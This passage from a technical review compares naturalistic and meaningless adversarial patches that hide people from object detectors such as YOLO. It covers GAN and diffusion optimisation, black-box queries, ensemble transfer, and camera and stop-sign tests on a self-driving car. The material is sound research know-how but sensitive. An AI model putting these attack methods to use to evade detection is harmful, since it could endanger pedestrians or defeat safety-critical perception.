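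*DAP* (2023) uses a similar loss, with weights of 1 for detection, 4 for similarity and 0.5 for smoothness, but measures similarity differently:

L_sim = (average over pixels of |p − s|)²

This formula averages the pixel differences and then squares the result. Suppose one patch differs from the picture by 0.1 at every pixel, while another matches it at 90% of the pixels and differs by 1 at the rest. Both have an average difference of 0.1, so L_sim is 0.01 for each. The mean squared difference, which is closer to the measure Zhou and colleagues use, is 0.01 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second. It therefore penalises drastic changes in a few places more than slight changes everywhere, while the *DAP* formula penalises them equally if the average difference is the same.

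The patch stays recognisable only because its pixels stay close to those of one particular picture. Neither formula measures meaning, so a sunflower shifted a few pixels to one side could incur a large penalty even though a person would see the same sunflower.

Zhou and colleagues varied λ and measured average AP on eight detectors. Their similarity score is 100 for the original picture and 0 for grey or random noise.

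| Weight λ | Similarity score | Average AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.59 | 32.30 |
| 1.5 | 56.77 | 34.39 |
| 2 | 68.14 | 33.98 |
| 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63 |
| 3 | 81.01 | 39.69 |
| Original picture, not optimised | 100 | 65.70 |

Raising the similarity term's weight from 1 to 3 weakens the attack, increasing AP by about seven points, though not steadily. Raising the weight from 0, where AP averaged roughly 25%, to 1 increases AP by about the same amount. Even at the highest weight, AP is 26 points lower than with the picture that the patch imitates.

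Some of the variation in the table may be chance. Zhou and colleagues also made two other patches with a weight of 2.5, one based on a picture of a person and one on a sunflower. AP averaged about 32% with the stronger patch and 35% with the weaker, compared with 36.63% in the table. A new picture or a new run can therefore shift AP more than half as much as tripling the weight.

### Searching inside a GAN

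A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training, the generator can produce realistic images on its own.

Hu and colleagues took a trained generator called BigGAN and looked for the list of numbers whose image hides people best. The list, known as the latent code z, has 120 numbers, and the image has 128 by 128 pixels. BigGAN also takes a class as input, which they usually fixed to "dog". Each step works as follows:

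patch = G(z)

L = average over images of max over boxes j of (objectnessⱼ × person scoreⱼ) + 0.1 · L_tv

new z = clip(z − η · ∇L, −τ, τ)

The gradient runs back through the detector, the patch and the generator to z, and η sets the step size. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, which would raise the loss.) Clipping keeps every number in z between −τ and τ. If τ is 2, for example, a value of 3.1 becomes 2 and −0.4 stays the same.

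The limit τ is there because the generator was trained on codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose numbers mostly lie close to 0. Codes far from 0 tend to produce unrealistic images. But τ is usually set to 50, which is very loose, since a random code of 120 numbers has less than a 1% chance of containing even one number farther than 4 from 0. The limit alone therefore doesn't guarantee a natural-looking patch.

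Hu and colleagues compared five patches and found that as the largest number in the code grew, AP fell and people ranked the patches as less natural. *DAP* reports that on YOLOv3, loosening the limit on that number from 1 to 50 lowered AP from 52.81% to 47.57%. Loosening it further to 100 raised AP to 49.67%, even though every code allowed at 50 was still allowed.

A small latent space may also make it harder to find a patch that works in real conditions. Hu and colleagues tried training with all their simulated distortions at once, including rotation, creases, blur and partial covering. On images with those distortions, AP on YOLOv4-tiny was 60.44%, barely better than the 63.37% for a patch trained without them. They suspect that the latent space contains no patch that works under all of the distortions. But blurring or partly covering any patch removes information, so the high AP alone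 doesn't show that the small latent space is the cause.

*DAP* changes the pixels directly for this reason, and reports a success rate of 84.56% on YOLOv3-tiny, compared with 30.8% for earlier methods. *DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite ranking for patches made against YOLOv4-tiny. The GAN patch succeeded 78.9% of the time on that detector, and the *DAP* patch 46.0%. The *DAP* tests included simulated creases in clothing, which could explain some of the disagreement.

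### Searching through a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it removes a little at a time until a picture emerges, and a written prompt steers what the picture shows. During training, the noisy images come from this formula:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

The value of a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At a = 0.25, the image is scaled by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. The attacks below use versions of Stable Diffusion, which applies this process to a compressed form of the image called a latent.

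*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) repeats this process at each step of the optimisation. The program adds noise to the current patch, up to about the halfway level, and removes it in three stages under a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a car." It then pastes the result onto people and passes the detector's gradient back through the denoising to the patch. If the patch has stopped looking like a car, denoising tends to make it look like one again.

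With too little noise, the patches resembled those from the GAN method. Too much noise made the gradient vanish, and the model produced attractive pictures unaffected by the attack. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the noise between 40% and 60% of the way through the schedule.

They also tested how much the prompt affects the attack. A dog patch made with the prompt throughout left AP on YOLOv4-tiny at 8.45%. When they used the prompt only for the starting picture, the patch lost its natural look and AP was 8.21%, so keeping the prompt barely weakened the attack in this case. The second patch still went through the diffusion model at every step, though, so the test did not include an unrestricted search.

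*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt fixed at "a dog, 8k" and adjusts the image's starting noise. It converts this noise into frequencies and limits how far each one can change. Each frequency affects the whole latent, so the changes spread out instead of damaging one spot. Miao and colleagues found that changing the noise directly made the patches look visibly worse.

They also exploit a detail of how Stable Diffusion follows a prompt. At each stage, it predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then combines the two:

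prediction = empty + ω · (prompted − empty)

The factor ω is usually well above 1, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Changing the numbers that represent the empty prompt therefore alters the picture while the instruction to draw a dog stays the same. On YOLOv2, AP was 67.52% with the unoptimised dog, 61.40% after adjusting only the empty prompt, 39.82% after adjusting only the starting noise, and 37.60% after adjusting both. Adjusting the empty prompt as well as the noise made a larger difference on six other detectors, where average AP was 55.42% with the noise alone and 44.13% with both.

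Wang and colleagues start from a picture the attacker chooses. They find the half-noised latent that the model would denoise back into that picture, change each value in it by at most 0.5, and denoise the result. Starting from pure noise would be less faithful to the picture, because small changes grow over the full 50 stages and the subject can disappear. The attacker can strengthen the attack by using a finished patch as the next starting picture. But each round allows another change of up to 0.5 per value, so the final patch can end up further from the original than it could in one round.

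In all these methods, a person chooses the subject. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, let the optimiser change it. Stable Diffusion represents each word in a prompt as a list of numbers. Their method starts with "A high quality image of a dog" and adjusts the numbers for "dog" as well as the starting noise:

new word = word − η₁ · ∂L/∂word

new noise = clip(noise − η₂ · sign(g), −τ, τ)

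Here g combines the current gradient with earlier ones. The program alternates between 15 rounds of updating the word and 200 rounds of updating the noise. A patch can start as an image of a dog and turn into something else, and the final numbers representing the word need not correspond to any real word.

The paper sets τ at 0.2. About 84% of values drawn from a standard normal distribution lie outside the range −0.2 to 0.2, so the second formula, taken literally, would clip most of the starting noise. In practice, the limit may apply to the change in the noise instead.

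### Why the best natural patch cannot be the best patch

Let A be the set of all possible patches of a given size, and N the natural-looking ones among them. For any loss L:

min over patches in A of L ≤ min over patches in N of L

The best natural-looking patch can be at most as effective as the best patch chosen without that restriction. Yan and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why earlier naturalistic patches are weak, and they let the prompt change to allow a wider range of patches.

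The argument needs no experiment, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is, and there would be no gap if the strongest pattern happened to look natural. It also applies to only one loss at a time. The patch that works best on the attacked detector may not work best on another, so a constraint could still improve transfer.

Most importantly, the argument compares the best patches that exist, not the ones an optimiser finds. An optimiser usually stops at a local optimum, where every small change makes the loss worse, though a much better patch may exist elsewhere. Suppose the best of all patches would leave AP at 2% and the best natural one at 8%. An unrestricted search that stops at 20% would produce a weaker patch than a restricted search that reaches 10%.

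The *DAP* experiment with three limits may be an example. If the optimiser had always found the best code, loosening the limit from 50 to 100 could not have made the loss worse. But AP rose by two points, so either the wider search found a code with a worse loss, or AP rose because it does not exactly track the loss.

### When a smaller search space helps

Restricting the patch can help much more when the attacker has no gradients. An attacker who can only submit images to the detector and read its scores learns one loss value per attempt.

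Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, studied this situation using a BigGAN generator. In each round, their program adds between 50 and 110 small random changes to the latent code, makes a patch from each altered code, and records the loss. It then estimates the gradient:

estimate = (1 / nσ) · Σ Lᵢ · εᵢ

Here εᵢ is one of the n random changes, σ is their scale, and Lᵢ is the resulting loss. Changes that led to a high loss get more weight, so moving the code in the opposite direction should lower the loss.

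Lapid and colleagues think that adequately estimating one step of the search takes two queries for each number being searched. A latent code of 120 numbers therefore needs 240 queries per step. Searching the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 pixel patch directly would need 393,216 queries per step, which exceeds their limit of 110,000 for the entire search.

The table shows the lowest AP that each kind of search achieved on two detectors. The last three rows are references that were not subject to the same query budget as the others. L-DETR is a transformer-based detector.

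| Search | What it changes | AP on Tiny-YOLOv3 (%) | AP on L-DETR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradient | Latent code | 23.2 | 57.3 |
| Estimated gradient | Pixels | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| Random search | Latent code | 68.2 | 87.0 |
| Random search | Pixels | 79.6 | 88.7 |
| Sparse-RS | Squares of pixels | 41.6 | 82.2 |
| Square Attack | Squares of pixels | 43.9 | 86.3 |
| True gradient, Hu and colleagues | Latent code | 16.9 | 86.6 |
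| True gradient, Thys and colleagues | Pixels | 8.4 | 85.9 |
| No patch | – | 100.0 | 95.4 |

The first two rows are the closest comparison, because both methods estimate the gradient from random changes. Moving the search from pixels to the latent code lowered AP on Tiny-YOLOv3 by more than 50 points. Lapid and colleagues tried eight settings of their own method and fewer for its rivals, which gives their method some advantage. But even the worst of the eight lowered AP to 33.4%, further than any other query-based attack did.

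With true gradients, the order on Tiny-YOLOv3 reverses. The unrestricted patch leaves AP at 8.4%, compared with 16.9% for the naturalistic one, as the subset argument would suggest. On L-DETR, both gradient attacks barely worked, while the query attack reached 57.3%. A pixel patch at least that strong must exist, since the naturalistic patch is itself made of pixels, but the gradient search failed to find one. Lapid and colleagues ran that search with its default settings, which came from work on other detectors.

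Restricting the search can help even if the resulting patch doesn't look natural. Sparse-RS and Square Attack build their patterns from small squares, and they did far better on Tiny-YOLOv3 than the other pixel searches. The Voronoi patterns described earlier also reduced a large search to 512 coordinates without depicting anything. The benefit may therefore come from a small search space that happens to contain strong patterns, whether or not they show a recognisable object.

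In fact, the query attack worked better when the patches had to look less like a particular object. Left alone, the search tended to produce abstract images, so Lapid and colleagues added a term that rewards an image classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Doubling the weight of this term raised AP on all five of their detectors, by between 1 and 9 points when averaged over the four population sizes. (Their text says that a higher weight strengthens the attack, which conflicts with these results.)

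### Do detectors ignore natural variation?

Hu and colleagues give another reason to expect a natural look to weaken an attack. An attack depends on distortions that strongly affect the detector. A good detector should ignore distortions that don't change what an object is, and a large set of training photographs contains most of the distortions that occur naturally. So the more natural a patch looks, the closer it should be to something the detector has learned to ignore.

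This goes further than the subset argument, because it implies that natural images are an especially poor place to look for a strong patch, not just a smaller one. Hu and colleagues' comparison of five patches doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because loosening the limit on the code makes the images less natural and also gives the optimiser more choice. A fairer test would compare BigGAN with a generator that also takes 120 numbers as input but produces abstract patterns.

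Results from ordinary pictures give the claim some support. With an unoptimised picture of a dog, Miao and colleagues measured an AP of 67.52% on YOLOv2, almost the same as the 67.75% that Zhou and colleagues reported for plain grey. Lin and colleagues found a larger difference across nine detectors, where average AP was 66.21% with an unoptimised generated picture and 72.78% with random noise. But the earlier controls showed that noise is a weak cover, so this difference is not strong evidence against the claim.

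An optimiser, however, searches for dogs that disrupt the detector, and these need not be typical. Miao and colleagues propose that some images of any subject are easy for people to recognise but still disrupt a detector. Their optimised dog lowered AP on YOLOv2 to 37.60%, and the best dog by Hu and colleagues lowered AP on YOLOv4-tiny to 8.67%. A detector may well be unaffected by most dogs in photographs but still be vulnerable to unusual ones that a generator can produce.

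### Does the subject of the picture matter?

Yan and colleagues reported the largest differences between subjects. They fixed the prompt, optimised only the starting noise, and tested the patches on YOLOv3.

| Prompt | Patch size in pixels | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A high-quality image of a dog | 512 × 512 | 24.24 |
| A photograph of an astronaut riding a horse | 512 × 512 | 25.35 |
| Cat stretching on sunlit windowsill | 512 × 512 | 53.88 |
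| A sunflower field under a bright blue sky | 512 × 512 | 60.11 |
| A high-quality image of a dog | 256 × 256 | 56.53 |

At the same resolution, AP varies by 36 points from one prompt to another. Yan and colleagues conclude that a badly chosen subject can lie far from any effective patch. But the subject's meaning doesn't explain this pattern very well. A dog and a cat are both common pets, but their results differ by 30 points, while those for the dog and the astronaut are almost the same.

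The idea that a patch works as evidence for a rival class doesn't explain the order either. COCO, the dataset used to train many of these detectors, has classes for both dogs and cats. If the presence of either animal were enough to weaken the evidence for a person, the cat patch should have done better.

The prompts also differ in much more than their subjects. A sunflower field is likely to produce many small yellow and green shapes below a large area of blue, while "A high-quality image of a dog" is more likely to produce one large animal with a few strong contrasts. The dog's larger shapes would survive shrinking better than the flowers. Colour could also matter, as it did for the Voronoi patterns.

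Resolution had nearly as large an effect as the subject. Generating the dog image at 256 by 256 pixels instead of 512 by 512 raised AP by 32 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion working better at the larger size. The larger image also has four times as many latent values for the optimiser to adjust, which could help regardless of image quality.

Yan and colleagues' full method, which adjusts the word as well as the noise, lowered AP to 22.87% at the smaller size, compared with 56.53% for the fixed dog. Adjusting only the word gave 32.97%. They attribute the improvement to moving between subjects, but the method also gives the optimiser extra numbers to adjust, which can change colour and texture as well as the subject. Restricting the search to real nouns would show how much the choice of subject contributes.

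Smaller changes of wording can matter as much as the noun. Miao and colleagues tried two subjects with two style words, attacking YOLOv2.

| Prompt | AP on YOLOv2 (%) | Average AP on six other detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a dog, 8k | 37.60 | 44.13 |
| a dog, portrait | 34.54 | 48.99 |
| a tree, 8k | 31.21 | 54.00 |
| a tree, portrait | 40.50 | 52.49 |

On YOLOv2, the tree patch beats the dog patch by about six points when the prompt includes "8k", but loses by about the same amount when it includes "portrait". On the other six detectors, the dog patch does better with either word. Miao and colleagues suggest that some subjects may be inherently better for attacks, but they don't establish why.

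Other comparisons are harder to interpret. On YOLOv4-tiny, Lin and colleagues obtained 7.75% with a car and 8.45% with a dog, a negligible difference. On the same detector, Hu and colleagues' peacock patch left AP at 25.16%, compared with 8.67% for their dog patch. But they had optimised the dog patch further, so the gap may partly reflect the extra optimisation. Their anime faces left AP at 34% to 40%, but these came from a different generator, StyleGAN2. Its latent code has 512 numbers, so a larger code evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger patch.

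To separate the effect of meaning from that of appearance, researchers would first need to repeat each prompt with several starting noises, since a single start could produce a large gap by chance. They would also need to test each picture before optimisation, to see whether some subjects already hide people better. They could then swap colours and layouts between subjects, for example by comparing a yellow dog repeated in small copies under a blue sky with a single large brown sunflower. If AP depended on the colours and the size of the shapes rather than the noun, the original spread in AP would have little to do with what the pictures mean.

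## Which kind of patch hides people better and transfers better?

In most direct comparisons, meaningless patches hide people better than recognisable ones, both from the detector under attack and from other detectors. The gap is sometimes small and depends heavily on the method, the detectors and the paper reporting the results. On the detector under attack, some recognisable patches now nearly match well-known meaningless ones, and in one set of camera tests they did better.

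### The same method with and without a picture

Zhou and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they made both kinds of patch with the same method. All the patches in the table were optimised against the same five versions of YOLO, and the only intended difference is whether the loss rewards resemblance to a chosen picture. The two recognisable patches are based on a person and a sunflower. The table shows AP in per cent.

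| Detector | Meaningless | Recognisable, stronger | Recognisable, weaker | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 23.93 | 30.26 | 32.09 | 67.75 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.09 | 31.39 | 25.66 | 76.22 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 6.04 | 13.49 | 21.69 | 80.69 |
| YOLOv4 | 26.72 | 27.31 | 36.43 | 75.22 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.77 | 22.74 | 28.74 | 76.89 |
| **Average, attacked detectors** | 16.9 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 75.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 34.95 | 42.07 | 45.96 | 61.75 |
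| SSD | 48.95 | 54.57 | 55.52 | 72.05 |
| YOLOv5 | 34.35 | 35.72 | 35.36 | 81.86 |
| **Average, other detectors** | 39.4 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 71.9 |

The meaningless patch gave the lowest AP on all eight detectors. On average, AP was about 8 points lower than with the stronger recognisable patch on the attacked detectors and 5 points lower on the others, but the difference was less than 1.5 points on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

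Imitating a recognisable picture made no clear difference to how well a patch's effect transferred. Compared with plain grey, the meaningless patch lowers AP by 58 points on the attacked detectors and by 32 on unfamiliar ones, so about 56% of its effect carries over. For the two recognisable patches, the figures are 55% and 57%. Imitating a picture weakened the patches by about the same proportion on both groups of detectors. The meaningless patch's lead is narrower on the unfamiliar detectors because all three patches are weaker there.

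This result depends on a single meaningless patch, which beat the best recognisable patch by about 7 points over all eight detectors. The three recognisable patches that Zhou and colleagues made with the same settings differed from one another by up to 4 points, so a second meaningless patch could have narrowed the gap.

### One meaningless patch against six naturalistic ones

Hu and colleagues compared their naturalistic patches with a single meaningless patch made using Thys and colleagues' method. The second-to-last column shows the naturalistic patch optimised against YOLOv2, and the last column shows the one optimised against the detector in that row.

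| Tested on | Meaningless patch | Naturalistic, from YOLOv2 | Naturalistic, from the tested detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 12.06 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 43.50 | 34.93 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 32.12 | 10.02 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 50.56 | 22.63 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 24.89 | 8.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 52.54 | 42.47 |

The single meaningless patch hid people better on every detector than the naturalistic patch optimised against that detector. It was three points ahead even on Faster R-CNN, although it was optimised against a YOLO model.

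Hu and colleagues don't say which version of YOLO the meaningless patch came from, so some of its results on the YOLO models may be white-box. Faster R-CNN is the one clear case of transfer. On that model, the meaningless patch lowered AP by 22 points more than plain grey did, and the naturalistic patch from YOLOv2 lowered it by 9 points more than grey.

Naturalistic patches may transfer better in the opposite direction, from Faster R-CNN to YOLO. The meaningless patch that Tan and colleagues optimised against Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on YOLOv2. But the naturalistic patch that Hu and colleagues optimised against Faster R-CNN reduced AP to 28.26% on YOLOv2, compared with 42.47% on Faster R-CNN itself. The patch that Yan, Zou and colleagues optimised against Faster R-CNN with their diffusion method, *Diff-NAT*, also left AP lower on YOLOv2 (26.14%) than on Faster R-CNN (31.99%).

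One possible explanation is that the generator cannot produce patterns that exploit quirks of Faster R-CNN, so the optimiser has to find patterns that work on more detectors. But Tan and colleagues used a different method and different settings. A proper test would optimise both kinds of patch against Faster R-CNN in the same way and then try them on YOLO.

### A recognisable patch that comes close

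*Diff-NAT* is the best evidence that a recognisable patch can be very strong. Yan, Zou and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv2 that reduced the detector's AP to 4.37%, about a third of the AP that remained under Hu and colleagues' patch. They report results for seven other attacks designed to look natural but for no meaningless patch, so comparing the two kinds requires figures from other papers. Three papers tested a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method on the same six detectors.

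| Tested on | *Diff-NAT* patch, from YOLOv2 | Thys method, in Hu and colleagues | Thys method, in *T-SEA* | Thys method, in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 4.37 | 2.13 | 5.66 | 4.69 |
| YOLOv3 | 50.97 | 22.51 | 40.26 | 47.59 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.27 | 8.74 | 18.07 | 34.24 |
| YOLOv4 | 30.08 | 12.89 | 48.49 | 58.74 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 26.00 | 3.25 | 24.44 | 33.82 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.03 | 39.41 | 39.27 | 43.11 |

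The number of detectors on which the *Diff-NAT* patch beats the meaningless one depends on the source of the figures: none with those from Hu and colleagues, two with those from *T-SEA*, and five with those from Zhou and colleagues. On YOLOv2, the differences are small with all three sets of figures. A recognisable patch can therefore be about as effective as a well-known meaningless one on the detector under attack.

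But the 2019 method is no longer the strongest way to make a meaningless patch. The *T-SEA* patch, optimised against YOLOv2, reduced that detector's AP to 1.73% and the average AP of the other five detectors in the table to 7%. With the *Diff-NAT* patch, the average AP of those five was 34%.

### Why papers disagree about the same patch

When attacked with the method of Thys and colleagues, YOLOv4 had an AP of 13% in one paper, 48% in another and 59% in a third. That range is far wider than the gap between meaningless and recognisable patches in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

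Patch size could explain a little of the 46-point difference. A plain grey patch left AP on YOLOv4 at 66.52% in Hu and colleagues' tests and 75.22% in Zhou and colleagues', so the first team's patches may have covered more of each person. But those results differ by only about nine points, too little to explain the whole difference. The teams may also have attacked different versions of YOLO or optimised their patches for different lengths of time.

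Other methods show similar discrepancies. Hu and colleagues optimised a naturalistic patch against YOLOv2 that reduced the detector's AP to 12.06% in their own tests, but a patch made by their method reduced it only to 37.96% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. With Wu and colleagues' meaningless patch, average AP was about 18% in their own experiments and 56% in Zhou and colleagues', though the two sets of detectors differed.

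Some tables also seem to mix new measurements with figures from earlier papers. For Hu and colleagues' patch from YOLOv4-tiny, Yan, Zou and colleagues report AP values that match the original paper to the second decimal on five of six detectors. On YOLOv4-tiny itself, they report 23.70% instead of 8.67%. Their own patch scored 9.64% there, which is 14 points better than the new figure but one point worse than the original.

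AP also depends on the choice of photographs. One of Hu and colleagues' patches gave an AP of 8.67% on the Inria pedestrian photographs and 0.51% on another collection's pictures of people running, walking and dancing. Hu and colleagues count the detector's own output on the clean image as the correct boxes, while Bayer and colleagues use human labels.

Finally, researchers usually test their own method against older ones, and the new method usually wins. They may have spent more time tuning it or chosen conditions that suit it. For instance, *T-SEA* reports a large improvement over the method of Thys and colleagues. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using patches from YOLOv5, and the older method did slightly better. Its average AP on the COCO dataset was 32.09%, against 34.23%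 for T-SEA (lower is better). The paper's own method came first, with 28.32%.

### Attacking several detectors at once

Attackers can greatly improve transfer without changing what a patch depicts. The most direct way is an ensemble attack, which optimises one patch against several detectors. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector does little to lower the others' scores, so the optimiser favours patterns that work on all of them.

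Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of combining the detectors' scores:

average loss = (1/M) · Σ fᵢ

maximum loss = max(f₁, …, f_M)

Here fᵢ is the confidence of detector i, and M is the number of detectors. Suppose two detectors give a person scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The average loss pushes both scores down at every step, while the maximum loss targets only the first score until it falls below 0.7. Averaging worked better in the tests, lowering the mean AP over eight detectors to 32.20%, compared with 51.80% for the maximum.

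They justify averaging with a proof that an ensemble's expected error is no greater than the average error of its members. That result concerns how well the combined detectors make predictions, and it doesn't establish that a patch optimised against them will work on a new detector. They also give a formula for the variance of the combined score:

variance = (σ²/M) · (1 + 2ρ)

σ² is the variance of each detector's score, and ρ is the correlation between detectors. The factor of 2 is right only for three detectors and should be M − 1 in general. With five detectors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², not 0.4σ². Similar detectors therefore add less than the printed formula suggests, and all five in the ensemble were versions of YOLO.

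Even so, the ensemble improved transfer. Recognisable patches optimised against a single YOLO model left average AP on Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv5 at between 50% and 67%, depending on the model, while the best ensemble patch left it at 44%. The original, unoptimised picture left it at 67.5%, so the weakest single-model patches lowered AP barely more than the picture did.

Optimising a patch against an ensemble of detectors doesn't always make it stronger. Hu and colleagues optimised a naturalistic patch against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together. On five of the six detectors they tested, it was weaker than the patch they optimised against YOLOv4-tiny alone. On Faster R-CNN, the ensemble patch left AP at 61.28%, about the same as a plain grey patch. Perhaps their generator could produce few patches that worked on all three models, or perhaps this patch needed more optimisation.

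For transfer, the variety of detector designs used in training may matter more than the number of detectors. Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch against Faster R-CNN and SSD, then tested it on YOLOv5. AP was 28.15%, nearly as low as the 25.24% for a patch trained on YOLOv5 itself with the method of Thys and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also adjust each detector's weight during training, but removing this step raised AP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

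### Getting an ensemble out of one detector

*T-SEA* achieves some of the same benefit with a single detector by varying every part of the optimisation. Its method slightly crops, rotates and recolours the training photographs. It also covers a random square of the patch with a single colour, so the attack can't depend too much on one area.

The third variation changes the detector itself. Many networks contain residual blocks, each of which calculates a change F(z) and adds it to its input z. *T-SEA* multiplies this change by a random factor:

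output = z + (β + α − α · β) · F(z)

α is a random number from a range centred on 1, and β is randomly 0 or 1. When β is 1, the factor is 1 and the block works normally. When β is 0, the factor is α, so the block's contribution becomes slightly stronger or weaker. The patch therefore faces a slightly different detector each time, even though the attacker has only one.

The researchers also changed the training schedule and made the patch smaller during training. They reason that a small patch has to rely on larger patterns, which survive when the patch shrinks further. The table shows AP on the attacked detector and average AP on seven others.

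| Patch made from | Thys method, attacked detector | Thys method, others | *T-SEA*, attacked detector | *T-SEA*, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 36.46 | 1.73 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 57.19 | 5.76 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.39 | 61.83 | 0.51 | 47.93 |

Transfer improved by 14 to 27 points, and the patches also became stronger against the detectors used to make them. None of these changes requires the patch to resemble anything. But the choice of detector matters as much as the method, since the older method with YOLOv2 transferred better than *T-SEA* did with YOLOv3.

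The *T-SEA* researchers borrow their explanation from the theory of machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones. The size of this failure has an upper limit that depends on how flexible the model is and how many examples it has seen:

extra error on new examples ≤ √((log c + log(1/σ)) / N)

Here c measures flexibility, N is the number of examples, and 1 − σ is the desired confidence that the limit holds. In a patch attack, the patch corresponds to the model, and the photographs and detectors are the examples. Varying the photographs and the detector imitates a larger N, while covering parts of the patch is meant to reduce c. The limit assumes independent examples, but altered copies of one detector are not independent, so the limit is more of an analogy than a guarantee here.

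In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, meaningless and recognisable patches kept almost the same share of their effect on unfamiliar detectors. That gives no sign that requiring a patch to look natural helps it transfer, though by the same reasoning it should, because the requirement leaves the optimiser fewer patterns to choose from. Even if such a restriction does help, the benefit needn't come from meaning.

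Bayer and colleagues improved transfer in another way. They made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector to resist it, made a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated this for several rounds. They tested the patches, all of them meaningless, on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 families, all related to the one under attack. When they trained the detector on only the newest patches, second-round patches transferred better than first-round ones, but later rounds tended to get worse. When they kept the earlier patches in the training, transfer tended to improve over the rounds, though unevenly.

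### In front of a camera

Zhou and colleagues' camera tests reverse their digital results. The table shows how often each patch changed YOLOv2's output across all the distances and angles they tried.

| Patch | Kind | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | Not optimised | 5.03 |
| Hu and colleagues, first patch | Naturalistic | 8.32 |
| Clothing texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues | Meaningless | 12.72 |
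| Thys and colleagues | Meaningless | 13.57 |
| Hu and colleagues, second patch | Naturalistic | 19.43 |
| Zhou and colleagues, first patch | Recognisable | 22.60 |
| Zhou and colleagues, second patch | Recognisable | 26.33 |

However, Zhou and colleagues did not include their own meaningless patch, which was the strongest in the digital tests. They compared their recognisable patches with other teams' meaningless ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the picture. The two patches by Hu and colleagues also differ by 11 points, and the patch by Thys and colleagues falls between them, so whether naturalistic patches win depends on which of them one picks.

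The conditions may also have favoured the new method. Zhou and colleagues displayed their patches on an iPad and had optimised them for its range of colours. The clothing texture is meant to cover a whole garment, so a small square of it is not a fair test of that method. Each patch was photographed between 1,194 and 1,646 times, and if the mix of distances and angles varied as well, that would affect the averages. Distance matters, since a patch by Zhou and colleagues succeeded 71.67% of the time at one metre, far above its overall rate.

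Other camera tests show that recognisable patches can work, but not that they work better than meaningless ones. Hu and colleagues filmed a person wearing a T-shirt printed with a naturalistic patch, about two metres from the camera, next to someone in an ordinary shirt. They did not test a meaningless patch for comparison. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame, and the person in the patched shirt in 24% to 38% of frames indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors.

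The size of the printed patch also varies between papers, so success rates from these tests are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues used a print of 40 by 30 centimetres, and Yan, Zou and colleagues used sheets of 40 by 40. In another pedestrian attack, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used patches of 24 by 24 centimetres, just over a third of the area of the 40 by 40 sheets.

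A test on stop signs shows why camera experiments also need plain patches. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) mounted three naturalistic patches and plain white and black squares on a sign in front of a small self-driving test car. They optimised the naturalistic patches against a medium-sized version of YOLOv5 and tested them on a smaller version that ran on the car.

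At 30 centimetres, the smallest naturalistic patches lowered the detector's confidence in the sign by 0.13 to 0.22, while plain squares of the same size did not lower it at all, so the pattern clearly mattered there. Averaged over all five distances, the largest naturalistic patches lowered confidence by 0.16 to 0.18, and the largest plain squares by 0.15 to 0.16. At 90 centimetres, the large white square lowered confidence more than any naturalistic patch. D'Urso and colleagues did not test an optimised meaningless patch, so it's unclear whether one would have done better.

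### Newer detectors

Recent results mostly agree with the older ones, but the comparisons are no better controlled. In white-box tests on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, Yan, Hu and colleagues report AP of 16.24% and 15.78% with the method of Thys and colleagues, and 25.47% and 24.12% with Hu and colleagues' naturalistic method. Their own method, TriPatch, left AP at 7.42% and 6.95%. It controls the patch's brightness, contrast and smoothness but doesn't make it resemble a particular picture.

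TriPatch lowers the detector's confidence, reduces the overlap between its boxes and the real person, and discourages confident boxes from overlapping one another. Yan, Hu and colleagues tested it at a higher image resolution than many earlier papers used. But many of their figures for older methods on older detectors match numbers published by Hu and colleagues or in *T-SEA*, so the rows may come from different test conditions. Some rows also combine white-box and transfer results.

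TriPatch transfers between YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. A patch made using one detector lowered the other's AP to 12.41% in one direction and 25.68% in the reverse. The paper's text and table labels conflict on which detector was used to make each patch, so it isn't clear which direction worked better.

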